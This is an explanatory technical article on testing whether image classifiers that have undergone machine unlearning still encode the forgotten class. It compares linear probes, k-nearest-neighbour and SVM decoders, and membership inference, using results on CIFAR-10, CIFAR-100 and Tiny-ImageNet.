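# Testing whether a neural network still encodes forgotten data: linear probes, k-NN and SVM decoders, and membership inference attacks

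## What it means for a network to have forgotten data, or still to encode it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it no longer reflects some of the data it learned from. For example, an unlearning method might target the airplane class in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Afterwards the classifier would never output "airplane" but would sort the other nine classes about as well as before. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning*, followed a run of this kind. Accuracy on airplanes dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, but simple classifiers that they trained on the network's internal activations picked out airplanes almost as well at the end of the run as at the start. Whether the network has forgotten airplanes therefore depends on whether "forgotten"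 refers to its outputs or its internal activations.

The reason for making a network forget data is often legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) points out that deleting the records is not enough, because attackers can still extract information about them from a network trained on them. Owners may also want to remove data that turned out to be mislabelled or harmful. Training a new network without the unwanted data solves the problem, but *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) notes that training a modern deep network may take several weeks and millions of dollars. Unlearning methods are attempts to get the same result with less time and money.

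The forget set is the training examples to remove, here the 5,000 airplane pictures among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The retain set is the other 45,000. The original model is the network trained on everything, and the unlearned model is that network after an unlearning method has altered it. The retrained model is a network trained from scratch on the retain set only, and most researchers use it as the standard of comparison. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set or forget-class examples that the model labels correctly, and retain accuracy is the same figure for the rest.

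### The deleted row

A classifier of this kind has two parts. A long stack of layers turns an image x into a vector of activations φ(x), called its features. In ResNet-18, the convolutional network behind most of the experiments on this subject, that vector has 512 entries. A single linear layer, the output layer, then turns the features into class scores:

f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

The matrix W has one row of 512 weights for each class, and b has one number for each class. To score "airplane", the network multiplies the features by the weights in the airplane row, sums the products and adds the airplane entry of b. It predicts the class with the highest score.

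If we now delete the airplane row and its entry in b, nine scores remain, so the network cannot output "airplane" and forget accuracy is exactly zero. The layers before the output layer have not changed, so every image, including those of airplanes, produces exactly the same features as before. Anyone with access to those features and some labelled airplane images could fit a new row and restore the class.

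An early paper, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), asks whether removing the output for the digit 9 from a digit recogniser would be enough to forget that digit. It also tests this kind of deletion as a baseline called "Hiding". On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, the network without that class's output had a test error of 21.0%, against 21.1% for the retrained model.

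Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, repeated the experiment and also examined the network's features. They zeroed the forgotten class's row and set its bias to −10,000, because a zeroed row alone gives a score of zero, which can still be the highest if the other nine scores are negative. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 classes, forget accuracy fell from 93.3% to 0. They measured distance to the retrained model as the gap in retain accuracy plus the gap in forget accuracy. It was 0.09 percentage points for this trivial edit, 0.08 for their own method, UnAct, and 0.29 for SSD, an established method. The edit sent 62.4% of the forgotten images to the same wrong class that the retrained model chose, compared with 65.5% for SSD and 31.4% for UnAct. But a linear classifier fitted to the features still separated the forgotten class from the others with a score of 0.992, where 0.5 is guessing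 and 1 is perfect. The original model had the same score because the edit did not change the features.

Some real methods work much like this. *Layer Attack Unlearning* (2023) presents one designed to alter only the output layer. Gao and colleagues took several methods that normally update the whole network and restricted them to the output layer. With random labels, one of the simplest, forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 was zero either way, and retain accuracy was slightly better under the restriction (93.39% against 92.93%). UnAct, however, also needs its changes to earlier layers. When Muizz and colleagues applied only its output-layer changes on the harder CIFAR-100, forget accuracy stayed at 41.4%, and adding the changes to earlier layers brought it to zero. So one can't tell from forget accuracy alone whether a method edited only the output layer or earlier layers too.

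*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that even if an unlearned model's scores match the retrained model's exactly, its features can still differ on the forget set. With ten classes and 512 features, there are many nonzero vectors z for which Wz = 0. Suppose we take a retrained model and add one such z to the features of every forget-set image. The scores stay the same, because W(φ(x) + z) = Wφ(x), but a suitable linear readout of the features will detect the shift. Yong, Ong and Chan call the theorem modest. It establishes that such networks exist, but leaves open whether any actual method produces one.

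### The methods under test

The same few unlearning methods turn up in most of the experiments.

- Gradient ascent (also "negative gradient" or NegGrad) reverses ordinary training on the forget set, changing the weights so that the loss on those examples rises. Many versions, such as NegGrad+, train on the retain set at the same time to limit the damage.
- Random labels gives the forget-set examples randomly chosen labels and trains the network a little further on them.
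- SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, also uses random labels but updates only the weights that matter most to the forget set, judging by the gradient of the loss.
- SCRUB treats the original model as a teacher and trains a copy to agree with it on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.
- SSD (selective synaptic dampening) estimates how important each weight is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, and shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important to the forget set.
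- Amnesiac unlearning, in the original sense of Graves and colleagues, keeps a log of the weight updates during training and later subtracts the ones from batches that contained forget-set examples.
- UNSIR generates noise that maximises the network's error on the forget class, trains on the noise to impair the relevant weights, and then repairs the network with retain data.

The name "Amnesiac" could refer to either of two methods that Graves and colleagues proposed, subtraction or a relabelling method nearly the same as random labels. In recent comparisons it probably refers to relabelling, because Yong and colleagues report a number of epochs and a learning rate for their Amnesiac runs, which fit relabelling much better than subtraction.

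### Retraining as the yardstick

A network that has forgotten data should behave like one retrained without it, which doesn't always mean failing on the forget set. The two criteria look alike when a whole class is removed, because a network trained without airplanes never outputs "airplane". They differ when the forget set is only part of a class. Golatkar and colleagues also removed just 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class, and the retrained model got only 19.3% of them wrong because it had learned from many other images of that class. Hiding the class, which had looked perfect when the whole class was removed, made the model get all 100 wrong and raised test error from the original model's 14.4% to 21.0%.

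Golatkar and colleagues use faces to illustrate the general point. Someone who has never seen a particular set of face photographs can still guess that the people in them have two eyes. No unlearning method could or should remove that knowledge. The method needs to remove the additional information, which nobody could have worked out from the retain set.

The standard definition makes this precise. Training involves chance, in the initial weights and the order of the data, so retraining ten times gives ten slightly different networks. One therefore compares probability distributions over networks. Let A be the training algorithm, D the full training data, S the forget set and U the unlearning method. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, state the definition as follows: U is an (ε, δ)-unlearning method if, for every dataset D,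 every forget set S and every set R of possible networks,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

This means that, for any property of a network, unlearning produces networks with that property almost exactly as often as retraining does. The number ε bounds the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference between them. If both ε and δ are zero, unlearning and retraining produce identical distributions of networks. Mercuri and colleagues call this exact removal, which retraining from scratch achieves trivially.

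Each test corresponds to some choice of R. Let R be the set of networks from whose features some decoder recovers more than 80% of airplanes, and suppose that 10% of retrained models fall in R. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the share of unlearned models in R can be at most e^0.1 × 10% + 1%, or about 12%, and because the definition is symmetric, it must also be at least about 8%. A method whose models land in R half the time therefore fails, but a method that stays within these bounds has passed only for this R, and the definition covers every R. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) sets δ to zero and makes the same point in terms of ε. Any one measurement gives only a lower bound on ε, so a test can show that ε is large, but no finite collection of tests can show that it is small.

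Mercuri and colleagues give a weaker version of the definition, which compares outputs on a given input instead of whole networks. If two distributions over networks are close, their outputs are close too, but the converse does not hold. A shift of the kind that Yong and colleagues constructed, for example, does not change the outputs on the training images. The reason to test features therefore comes from the definition that compares whole networks.

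Every version of the definition also describes a method over many random runs, while a tester usually has only one unlearned network to examine. Yong and colleagues partly address this by retraining ten models to see how much they differ from one another before judging how far an unlearned model is from them.

### Removing examples and removing a concept

Everything so far concerns the influence of the particular examples in S. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two goals. They propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and reserving "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent.

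They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. Without the influence of those three examples, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. If the goal is instead to remove the concept "circle or star", the model should misclassify every circle and star, including those outside the forget set, and still classify the other shapes correctly.

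The target for removing examples is A(D∖S), a network trained without S. The target for removing a concept is A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every training example of the concept and S may be only a sample of S_full. The (ε, δ) definition above, with S as the forget set, covers only the removal of examples.

Removing examples and removing a concept can require very different changes to a network. Suppose S holds a few typical cat photographs out of thousands. A network trained without them would behave much the same, so removing the examples requires almost no change, whereas removing the concept "cat" would require drastic changes. Removing an example does change the result if the example is a cat photograph mislabelled "chair", because a network labels that photograph "chair" only if it was in the training data.

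If the forget set contains all 5,000 airplanes, S and S_full are the same set, so the distinction doesn't matter for the airplane classifier. It matters when the owner has only a few of the airplane images. Muizz and colleagues tested concept removal by giving each method five images of a CIFAR-10 class and then checking whether the model had forgotten the whole class. SSD was 0.29 points from retraining when it had the full class, but 89.85 points away when it had five images. UnAct stayed within 0.21 points of retraining with five images.

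Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of concept removal needs a well-defined S_full, which some capabilities don't have. Their example is edge detection, which a network may learn from almost any picture. This limit also matters for airplanes, because a network can learn much of what it needs to tell an airplane from a frog without training on any airplanes.

### Three senses of "still encodes"

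When a researcher reports that an unlearned model still encodes the airplane class, the sentence can mean any of three things.

Saying that a network still encodes forgotten data may mean that its features carry some information about whether a picture shows an airplane. Formally, the mutual information between features and label is above zero, so knowing φ(x) changes the odds at least a little. This is a very weak requirement. Airplane photographs tend to contain more sky than frog photographs, so any network whose features vary with the amount of blue in the picture meets it. The information may also be in a form that no practical procedure could read.

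A stronger claim is that a decoder of some stated kind can extract the class. A decoder is any classifier that a tester trains on the network's features while leaving the network frozen. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses the word this way, describing a linear decoder as a measure of whether class information "remains linearly accessible". The study also tries a decoder that compares new images with the average of a few examples of the forgotten class. The claim includes both the kind of decoder and the amount of labelled data used to train it. If a linear decoder fails, another kind may still succeed.

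The claim may instead be that the network encodes more information about airplanes than a retrained model would. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024), for example, reports that several unlearned models, unlike the retrained model, keep a significant capacity to recognise the forgotten class.

The retrained model encodes the airplane class in the first two senses, because a linear decoder recovers airplanes from its features far more often than chance. It cannot encode the class in the comparative sense, because it is the standard for that comparison. Gao and colleagues attribute the decoder's success to transfer, meaning that features a network learns from nine classes are useful for the tenth.

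A network can also differ from a retrained model without encoding more about the forgotten data. Yong and colleagues scored how closely a network's features for the forget set resemble those of their ten retrained models, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Another retrained model, not among the ten, scored 0.800, and the original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.580. The network unlearned with Amnesiac scored only 0.087. Its features were much less like the retrained models' than the original model's were, but the score alone doesn't show whether they hold more information about airplanes or less.

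Researchers disagree about how to judge a network from which less of the forgotten data can be recovered than from a retrained model. Gao and colleagues designed methods that tie each row of the output layer to the average features of its class, so that changing the row alone is no longer enough to forget the class. In many of their runs, a linear decoder then recovered fewer forgotten images than it did from the retrained model, and they count this as a strength. Under the (ε, δ) definition, recovering fewer is a departure from the target, just as recovering more would be. The definition seems the better guide for erasing one person's records, because a network that is unusually bad at something may reveal what its owner removed. Someone removing a dangerous capability has less reason to stop at the retrained model's level.

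### Which class, or which examples

The tests fall into two families. Linear probes, k-nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines are decoders, which testers mostly use to identify an image's class. The images can be ones that no network trained on, so success is evidence about the class in general, not about any particular training image. Testers use membership inference attacks to try to determine whether a given example was in the training set.

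Decoders are therefore mainly useful for testing whether a concept has been removed, and membership attacks for testing whether particular examples have. Triantafillou and colleagues warn against using a membership attack on the forget set to check that a dangerous behaviour is gone, because the attack may fail on every example in the set while the network keeps the behaviour it learned from similar examples outside the set. Gao and colleagues leave membership attacks out of their study of class forgetting for a similar reason. Conversely, if someone asks a company to delete a single photograph of an airplane, a decoder's success at detecting airplanes from the network's features is not evidence that the photograph left a trace.

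## Linear probes: training a new output layer on frozen features

The simplest way to check whether airplanes are still recoverable from a network's features is to replace its output layer. The tester fits a new one to the same features using the correct labels, then counts how many airplanes it gets right. Before this technique was used in unlearning, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a general tool for studying ordinary networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points, because fitting a probe leaves the network unchanged.

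A layer can't add information about an image, so information about the correct label can't increase with depth. Yet in Alain and Bengio's results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, probe error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer before the output. The deeper layers hold no more information about the class, but they arrange it so that a linear classifier can use it, which is what a linear probe measures. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in an image file. The printout may hold more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

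### Fitting and scoring the probe

To test an unlearned model, one proceeds as follows.

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the test can change its weights.
2. Run the training images through it, from both the forget set and the retain set, and save each feature vector φ(x) with its true label. An airplane gets the label "airplane", whatever the network now calls it.
3. Fit a new linear layer to these pairs.
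4. Run new test images through the frozen network and the new layer, and record the share of forgotten-class images that come out with the right label.

With N training images, the third step means choosing a weight matrix V and a vector c that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ log softmax(Vφ(xᵢ) + c)_{yᵢ} + (λ/2)‖V‖²

The softmax function turns class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the probe gives each image's true label yᵢ a high probability. The optional second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, V and c have 5,130 parameters in total, while the frozen network has about 11 million. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

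In *ESC*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) call the same test the Knowledge Retention score. *SCOPE* (2026) describes it as the standard audit in "source-free" class unlearning, where methods work without access to the retained data. Lee and colleagues report the score on the forget set and on new images of the forgotten class, and the two can differ a lot. After random-label unlearning of one CIFAR-10 class in a small convolutional network, the probe labelled 98.1% of the forget set correctly but only 73.0% of the new images. The probe had trained on the forget set with the correct labels, so its accuracy on new images better indicates what the features reveal about the class.

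### Choices that move the score

Most testers probe the last layer before the output. Halfway through Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, probe error was still 77%, so high probe error at an early layer is weak evidence that the class is gone. But an unlearning method could pass a test of the last layer alone by scrambling that layer and leaving earlier ones intact. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* therefore tests several depths. At each depth, it freezes the layers up to that point and retrains all the later ones to tell forget-set images from the rest. On CIFAR-10, networks unlearned with SCRUB scored close to the retrained model, while those unlearned with random labels or SalUn scored close to the original.

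The number of labelled forget-class images also affects a probe's accuracy. In another experiment, the same study fitted new output layers using only 2% of CIFAR-10's training images, roughly 100 per class. The new layers correctly classified over 82% of the forgotten class's images when the network had been unlearned with random labels or SalUn, but at most 41% when it had been retrained. With all 5,000 labelled images of the class, Gao and colleagues' probe reached 77% on retrained models. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their own networks. The gap probably arises because a probe with thousands of examples can learn a class almost from scratch using general-purpose features, while a probe with few examples does well mainly when the network already groups that class's images together.

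Regularisation and training length affect how much class information the probe can detect. A large λ, or a short run from small initial weights, favours directions in which the features vary a lot, so the probe may miss a faint trace of the class. If λ is zero and a linear layer can separate the classes perfectly, the loss has no minimum because larger weights always lower it a little more, and the tester has to decide when to stop. With enough features, a probe can fit even random labels, and Alain and Bengio warn that its measurements would then be meaningless. They stopped training according to the error on separate validation images, and for very large layers they used a random subset of the features or averaged over positions in the image. Gao and colleagues' tables of settings give learning rates and epochs for the unlearning methods but none for the probe, which makes their scores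 harder to reproduce exactly.

The last choice is whether to train the probe on labels for all classes or on just two labels, "forgotten" and "retained". With two labels, accuracy is misleading, because a probe that predicts "retained" for every CIFAR-10 image is right 90% of the time. Testers therefore often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random forgotten image gets a higher "forgotten" score than a random retained one.

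A network can pass a test that uses labels for all classes but fail one that uses only two labels. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) call a class unrecognisable if probes trained with all-class labels can't name it, and undetectable if two-label classifiers can't pick it out. Their method, ERASE, edits each forgotten-class feature vector to resemble the features of a randomly chosen retained class. New classifiers trained on the edited features then rarely recognise the forgotten class. But ERASE has to estimate where the retained classes' features lie, and Cai and colleagues prove that a detector may still separate edited features from genuine ones almost perfectly. Only a variant that stores the mean and covariance of every class beforehand also kept detectors near chance.

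### Probe scores after unlearning

Gao and colleagues used all-class labels and the full training data. They tested seven unlearning methods: NegGrad+, random labels, SalUn, SCRUB, UNSIR, fine-tuning and a method based on singular value decomposition (SVD). Fine-tuning only continues training on the retain set, in the hope that the network will forget the rest. The SVD method finds the activation directions most specific to the forgotten class and suppresses them in the weights without further training.

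The researchers used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the deeper ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On each dataset, they tested the methods on forgetting either one class or several (3 in CIFAR-10, 10 in CIFAR-100 and 20 in Tiny-ImageNet). They averaged results over several choices of what to forget, and for single-class forgetting on CIFAR-10 they used each of the ten classes in turn. The table gives forget accuracy on test images for three of the six settings, first for the network's own output and then for the probe.

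| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 class (output / probe) | CIFAR-100, 10 classes (output / probe) | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes (output / probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% / 94.0% | 75.9% / 75.9% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Random labels | 0.0% / 92.5% | 0.0% / 72.1% | 1.0% / 57.8% |
| SalUn | 0.0% / 92.6% | 0.1% / 72.7% | 3.4% / 56.5% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% / 85.3% | 14.6% / 67.6% | 9.7% / 61.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% / 74.8% | 0.3% / 66.9% | 5.5% / 56.9% |
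| NegGrad+ | 0.0% / 67.1% | 0.3% / 62.3% | 0.0% / 54.7% |
| SVD | 0.0% / 61.8% | 55.6% / 74.1% | 59.0% / 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.7% / 89.7% | 65.0% / 74.5% | 50.9% / 63.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random labels and SalUn removed the class from the model's output but left the probe within two points of its score on the original model. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD did change the features, lowering the probe's score by 19 to 32 points. The probe still recovered the class of well over half of the forgotten images, but that alone doesn't show that these methods failed, because it recovered even more from retrained models.

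The results for single classes of the larger datasets are much noisier. With one CIFAR-100 class forgotten, the probe averaged 79.0% after random labels, higher than its 75.0% average on the original model. The averages cover five classes with 100 test images each, and the standard deviation between classes was about 12 points. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports probe scores from 36% to 78% for ten separate classes after Boundary Shrink, a method that retrains forget-set images towards the nearest wrong class. Some classes are harder than others, so a single-class score needs to be compared with the original model's score for the same class.

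Gao and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. With three CIFAR-10 classes forgotten, the probe scored 98.3% after random-label unlearning and 95.8% after NegGrad+, compared with 98.2% on the original model. None of the methods was designed to undo the ImageNet training, which probably supplied most of the features that separate CIFAR-10 classes.

Lee and colleagues found similar results in their small convolutional network. After unlearning had removed one CIFAR-10 class from the output, the probe correctly classified 83.8% of new images of that class with SalUn and 85.6% with *Layer Attack Unlearning*, compared with 86.4% for the original network. The result for *Layer Attack Unlearning* is as expected, since the method is designed to alter only the output layer. Lee and colleagues' own method, ESC, removes the directions in which the forget set's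 features are strongest from every feature vector. It reduced the probe's accuracy on the class to 8.2%.

### The misaligned class weight

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between output and probe to neural collapse, a regular arrangement of features that tends to appear when a classifier trains until it makes almost no errors on its training data. Each image's features shrink towards the mean for its class. The class means, measured from their common centre, spread as far apart as possible. Each row of the output layer points in the same direction as its class's mean, and the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean. *POUR* (2025) gives the inner product between the directions of any two class means as −1/(C−1) for C classes, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes and 120 degrees for three.

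The means of three classes fit in two dimensions, so this example uses airplane, frog and ship, with means a = (1, 0), f = (−0.5, 0.87) and s = (−0.5, −0.87). In the original model, the rows of the output layer are the same three vectors. An airplane image has features a, so it scores 1 for airplane and −0.5 for both frog and ship.

NegGrad, applied to the airplane class, minimises the average loss on frogs and ships, minus the loss on airplanes, plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty there would be no minimum, because the loss on airplanes could grow without limit. Every step lowers the airplane score of airplane images, which pushes the airplane row away from a and eventually past zero. It also raises the frog and ship scores of the same images, which mixes a little of a into those two rows. According to Gao and colleagues' Proposition 1, if the class means stay fixed, the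 airplane row becomes −(1−γ)a, which points directly away from its own class, and the frog and ship rows become proportional to αf + βa and αs + βa, where α, β and γ all lie between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.8, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, the scores change like this:

| Image | Airplane score | Frog score | Ship score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, before | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Airplane, after | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
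| Frog, before | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Frog, after | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.55 |

The network now classifies airplanes as frogs or ships, but it still classifies frogs correctly. The output layer's frog row has rotated only about 22 degrees, while its airplane row has rotated 180. The features of all the airplanes are still at a, so a probe only has to fit a row pointing in that direction to classify them correctly.

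Real networks show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues measured the distance between each row's direction and the direction of its class mean. This distance is 0 when the two directions match and 2 when they are opposite. When they unlearned single classes of CIFAR-10, the distance barely changed for the retained classes and rose for the forgotten one.

The proposition rests on strong assumptions. Its corollary, that forget accuracy falls to zero, applies to a classifier that compares the angles between features and rows. An ordinary network compares raw scores, which also depend on the length of each row. With α = 0.9, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, an airplane would score −0.10 for airplane and −0.40 for frog and ship, so the network would still classify it correctly. The conditions on α, β and γ therefore don't guarantee forgetting in a real network, and the evidence that it happens comes from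 the experiments. Neural collapse is also a matter of degree, and *Representation Unlearning* (2026) reports that its extent varies between pretrained models.

Of the proposition's assumptions, fixed class means are the hardest to reconcile with the probe scores. If NegGrad+ did not change the features, the probe would recover about 94% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, but it recovers only 67%. The proposition is about the NegGrad objective, but its description of intact features and a reversed output-layer row fits random labels and SalUn better.

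### Unlearning in the output layer alone

All seven of Gao and colleagues' methods still worked when they could update only the output layer, as expected if turning one of its rows is enough to forget a class. With one CIFAR-10 class to forget, each method brought forget accuracy to 0.01% or lower. Retain accuracy was mostly higher than when the methods could update the whole network, rising from 91.4% to 93.1% for SCRUB and from 91.8% to 94.5% for UNSIR. Restricting fine-tuning to the output layer lowered its forget accuracy from 47.7% to zero. The restriction did some harm with ten CIFAR-100 classes to forget, raising forget accuracy from 0.1% to 4.2% for SalUn and lowering retain accuracy from 70.8% to 66.9% for NegGrad+. A probe would score the same on all of these restricted networks as on the original model, because their features are unchanged.

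An earlier version of the experiment, in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, went further in imitating a retrained model. It trained only the output layer, using the original model's scores as targets but with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, while the five other methods in the comparison took about 30 to 60 times as long. Its result on a membership inference attack was also closer to the retrained model's than that of any other method.

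Editing only the output layer is sufficient, but this doesn't prove that methods free to change every layer change only that one. Lee and colleagues measured how much each layer's weights had changed relative to their original size, and the output layer's change dominated for every method. They attribute this to the loss functions, which depend on the final scores and so can be reduced by changing the last layer. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) instead froze the output layer and let methods change only the features. The overall performance of Boundary Expand dropped sharply. This method trains the network to assign forget-set images to an extra class and then deletes that class from the output, so it depends on the frozen layer.

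At larger scale, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, had a ResNet-50 forget 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and compared features by their geometry instead of fitting a probe. For every method they tried, the unlearned model's features were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. The probe scores for NegGrad+ and SCRUB on CIFAR-10 show that some methods alter the features substantially, but none of these measurements suggests that they alter them thoroughly.

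### Tying the output layer to the class means

Gao and colleagues' tied output layer prevents an unlearning method from lowering forget accuracy by changing only the output layer. At the start of each epoch, they compute the mean features of every class, subtract the overall mean, scale the results to length one and use them as the rows of the output layer. The unlearning method then updates only the layers below, so to lower forget accuracy it has to break up the cluster of airplane features or move it in among the other classes.

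The table compares ordinary and tied versions of five methods, with one CIFAR-10 class forgotten.

| Method | Output forget accuracy, ordinary → tied | Probe forget accuracy, ordinary → tied |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.0% → 80.7% | 92.5% → 85.7% |
| SalUn | 0.0% → 78.1% | 92.6% → 84.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% → 54.5% | 67.1% → 68.0% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% → 33.8% | 74.8% → 60.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% → 12.9% | 85.3% → 31.2% |

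Tying hardly reduces retain accuracy, which stays between 91.8% and 94.3%, but it can weaken forgetting at the output. With random labels, it reduced forgetting there by 81 points while increasing it in the features by only 7, and with NegGrad+ it brought no gain in the features. Of the five methods, only UNSIR did well at both the output and the features, and only its tied version left the probe with less than it gets from retrained models in all six settings. Gao and colleagues' summary that the tied methods consistently beat retraining by this measure therefore overstates the results of the other four.

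The drawback in the output may matter less than it appears to from the table. An owner who wants the network to stop predicting "airplane" can still delete the airplane row after the tied unlearning, without losing any improvement in the features.

The vision transformer results show that a low probe score doesn't always mean the features have lost the information. After unlearning one CIFAR-100 class with the tied version of random labels, the network still classified 55.2% of the forgotten images correctly, but the probe got only 24.6% right. SalUn and NegGrad+ show the same gap of about 30 points. The network's own output layer is a linear classifier on those features, so a probe with the same weights should score about as well. The forgotten class makes up only 1% of the probe's training data, so a probe can fit the other 99 classes well and this one poorly, especially if training stops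 early. The low scores in these runs reflect how the probe was fitted, since the network was still using information the probe missed.

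## k-nearest-neighbour and support vector machine decoders

A linear probe's score depends partly on how the tester fits it, as the vision transformer results showed. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) decoder avoids that problem because it has nothing to fit. It stores labelled feature vectors and labels a new image by a vote among the closest ones. A support vector machine (SVM) needs fitting, but with a suitable kernel it can learn a curved boundary and so detect a class that no straight boundary separates from the rest.

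### A vote among neighbours

To build a k-NN decoder, the tester saves labelled feature vectors, as for a linear probe. For each test image, the decoder measures the distance from the image's features to every saved vector, takes the k nearest and predicts their most common label.

Suppose a network has only two features and the tester has stored images of three airplanes and three frogs. A new test image has features (2, 2). The table lists the stored images from nearest to farthest.

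| Stored image | Features | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | (2.5, 2) | 0.50 | 0.994 |
| Frog | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.949 |
| Frog | (1, 3) | 1.41 | 0.894 |
| Frog | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0.707 |
| Airplane | (4, 3) | 2.24 | 0.990 |
| Airplane | (4, 4) | 2.83 | 1.000 |

Using Euclidean distance, the decoder predicts "airplane" with k = 1 and "frog" with k = 3 (two votes to one) and k = 5 (three to two). With k = 6 the vote is tied, so the tester needs a tie-breaking rule. Kim and colleagues, who use k = 5, pick the tied class with the lowest index and report that ties were rare.

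With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled image can decide the prediction. A larger k averages over more images but includes more distant ones, which may come mostly from other classes. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) measured the effect of k on frozen features, using photographs of ancient writing in 218 classes. Accuracy rose from 13.74% at k = 1 to 16.99% at k = 20 for a network trained on cuneiform, and from 6.07% to 8.35% for one trained on ImageNet. The cuneiform network was more accurate at every k, but scores from different networks are comparable only at the same k.

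A large k is risky when the tester has few labelled images of the forgotten class. With five labelled airplane images and k = 20, all five could be among the neighbours and still be outvoted by six frog images. Weighting the votes by similarity helps. *Masked Swingers* (2026), which studies image features but not unlearning, gives exp(s/T) votes to a neighbour with cosine similarity s. With T = 0.1, a neighbour at similarity 0.9 counts 2.7 times as much as one at 0.8. That study chose k and T on the same images it used for the final scores, which probably makes the scores a little too high. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) chose its settings on separate validation images, which is safer.

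### Distance and scale

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two feature vectors. In the example, the image at (4, 4) is the farthest from (2, 2) by Euclidean distance but the most similar by cosine, because it lies in the same direction. The three most similar images by cosine are all airplanes, so the prediction for k = 3 changes from frog to airplane.

To compute cosine similarity, one scales every vector to length one and takes dot products. For vectors u and v of length one,

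‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so after this scaling, both measures pick the same neighbours. The choice matters only when the lengths of the feature vectors differ in some informative way. If an unlearning method shrank every airplane's features without changing their direction, k-NN with cosine similarity would recover airplanes as well as before. But if airplanes differed from other classes only in length, it would miss them.

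Rescaling a single feature can also change the vote. If we triple the first feature of every image in the example, the distance to the nearest airplane grows from 0.5 to 1.5, while the distance to the frog at (2, 1) stays at 1. The prediction for k = 1 changes from airplane to frog, although the features hold the same information. A linear probe trained without a weight penalty could still make the same predictions, with one weight divided by three.

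An unlearning method could therefore lower a k-NN score by inflating features that have nothing to do with the forgotten class. *Masked Swingers* guards against differences in scale by standardising each feature, subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. However, this gives a feature that barely varies, and may be mostly noise, as much influence as any other.

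### How close one neighbour comes to the best possible

Kim and colleagues cite *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (1967) for the method. In that paper, Cover and Hart proved that, as the number of stored examples grows without limit, the error of the one-neighbour rule is at most twice the lowest error that any decoder could reach on the same features.

The reasoning is short. Suppose that at some point in feature space, 90% of images are airplanes and 10% are frogs. The best possible decoder always predicts "airplane" there and is wrong 10% of the time. With enough stored examples, the nearest neighbour lies almost exactly at that point, so it too is an airplane with probability 90%, independently of the test image. The two labels differ with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, which is just under twice 10%. Averaging over all points, and writing R* for the lowest possible error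 and R for the one-neighbour error, gives, for two classes,

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

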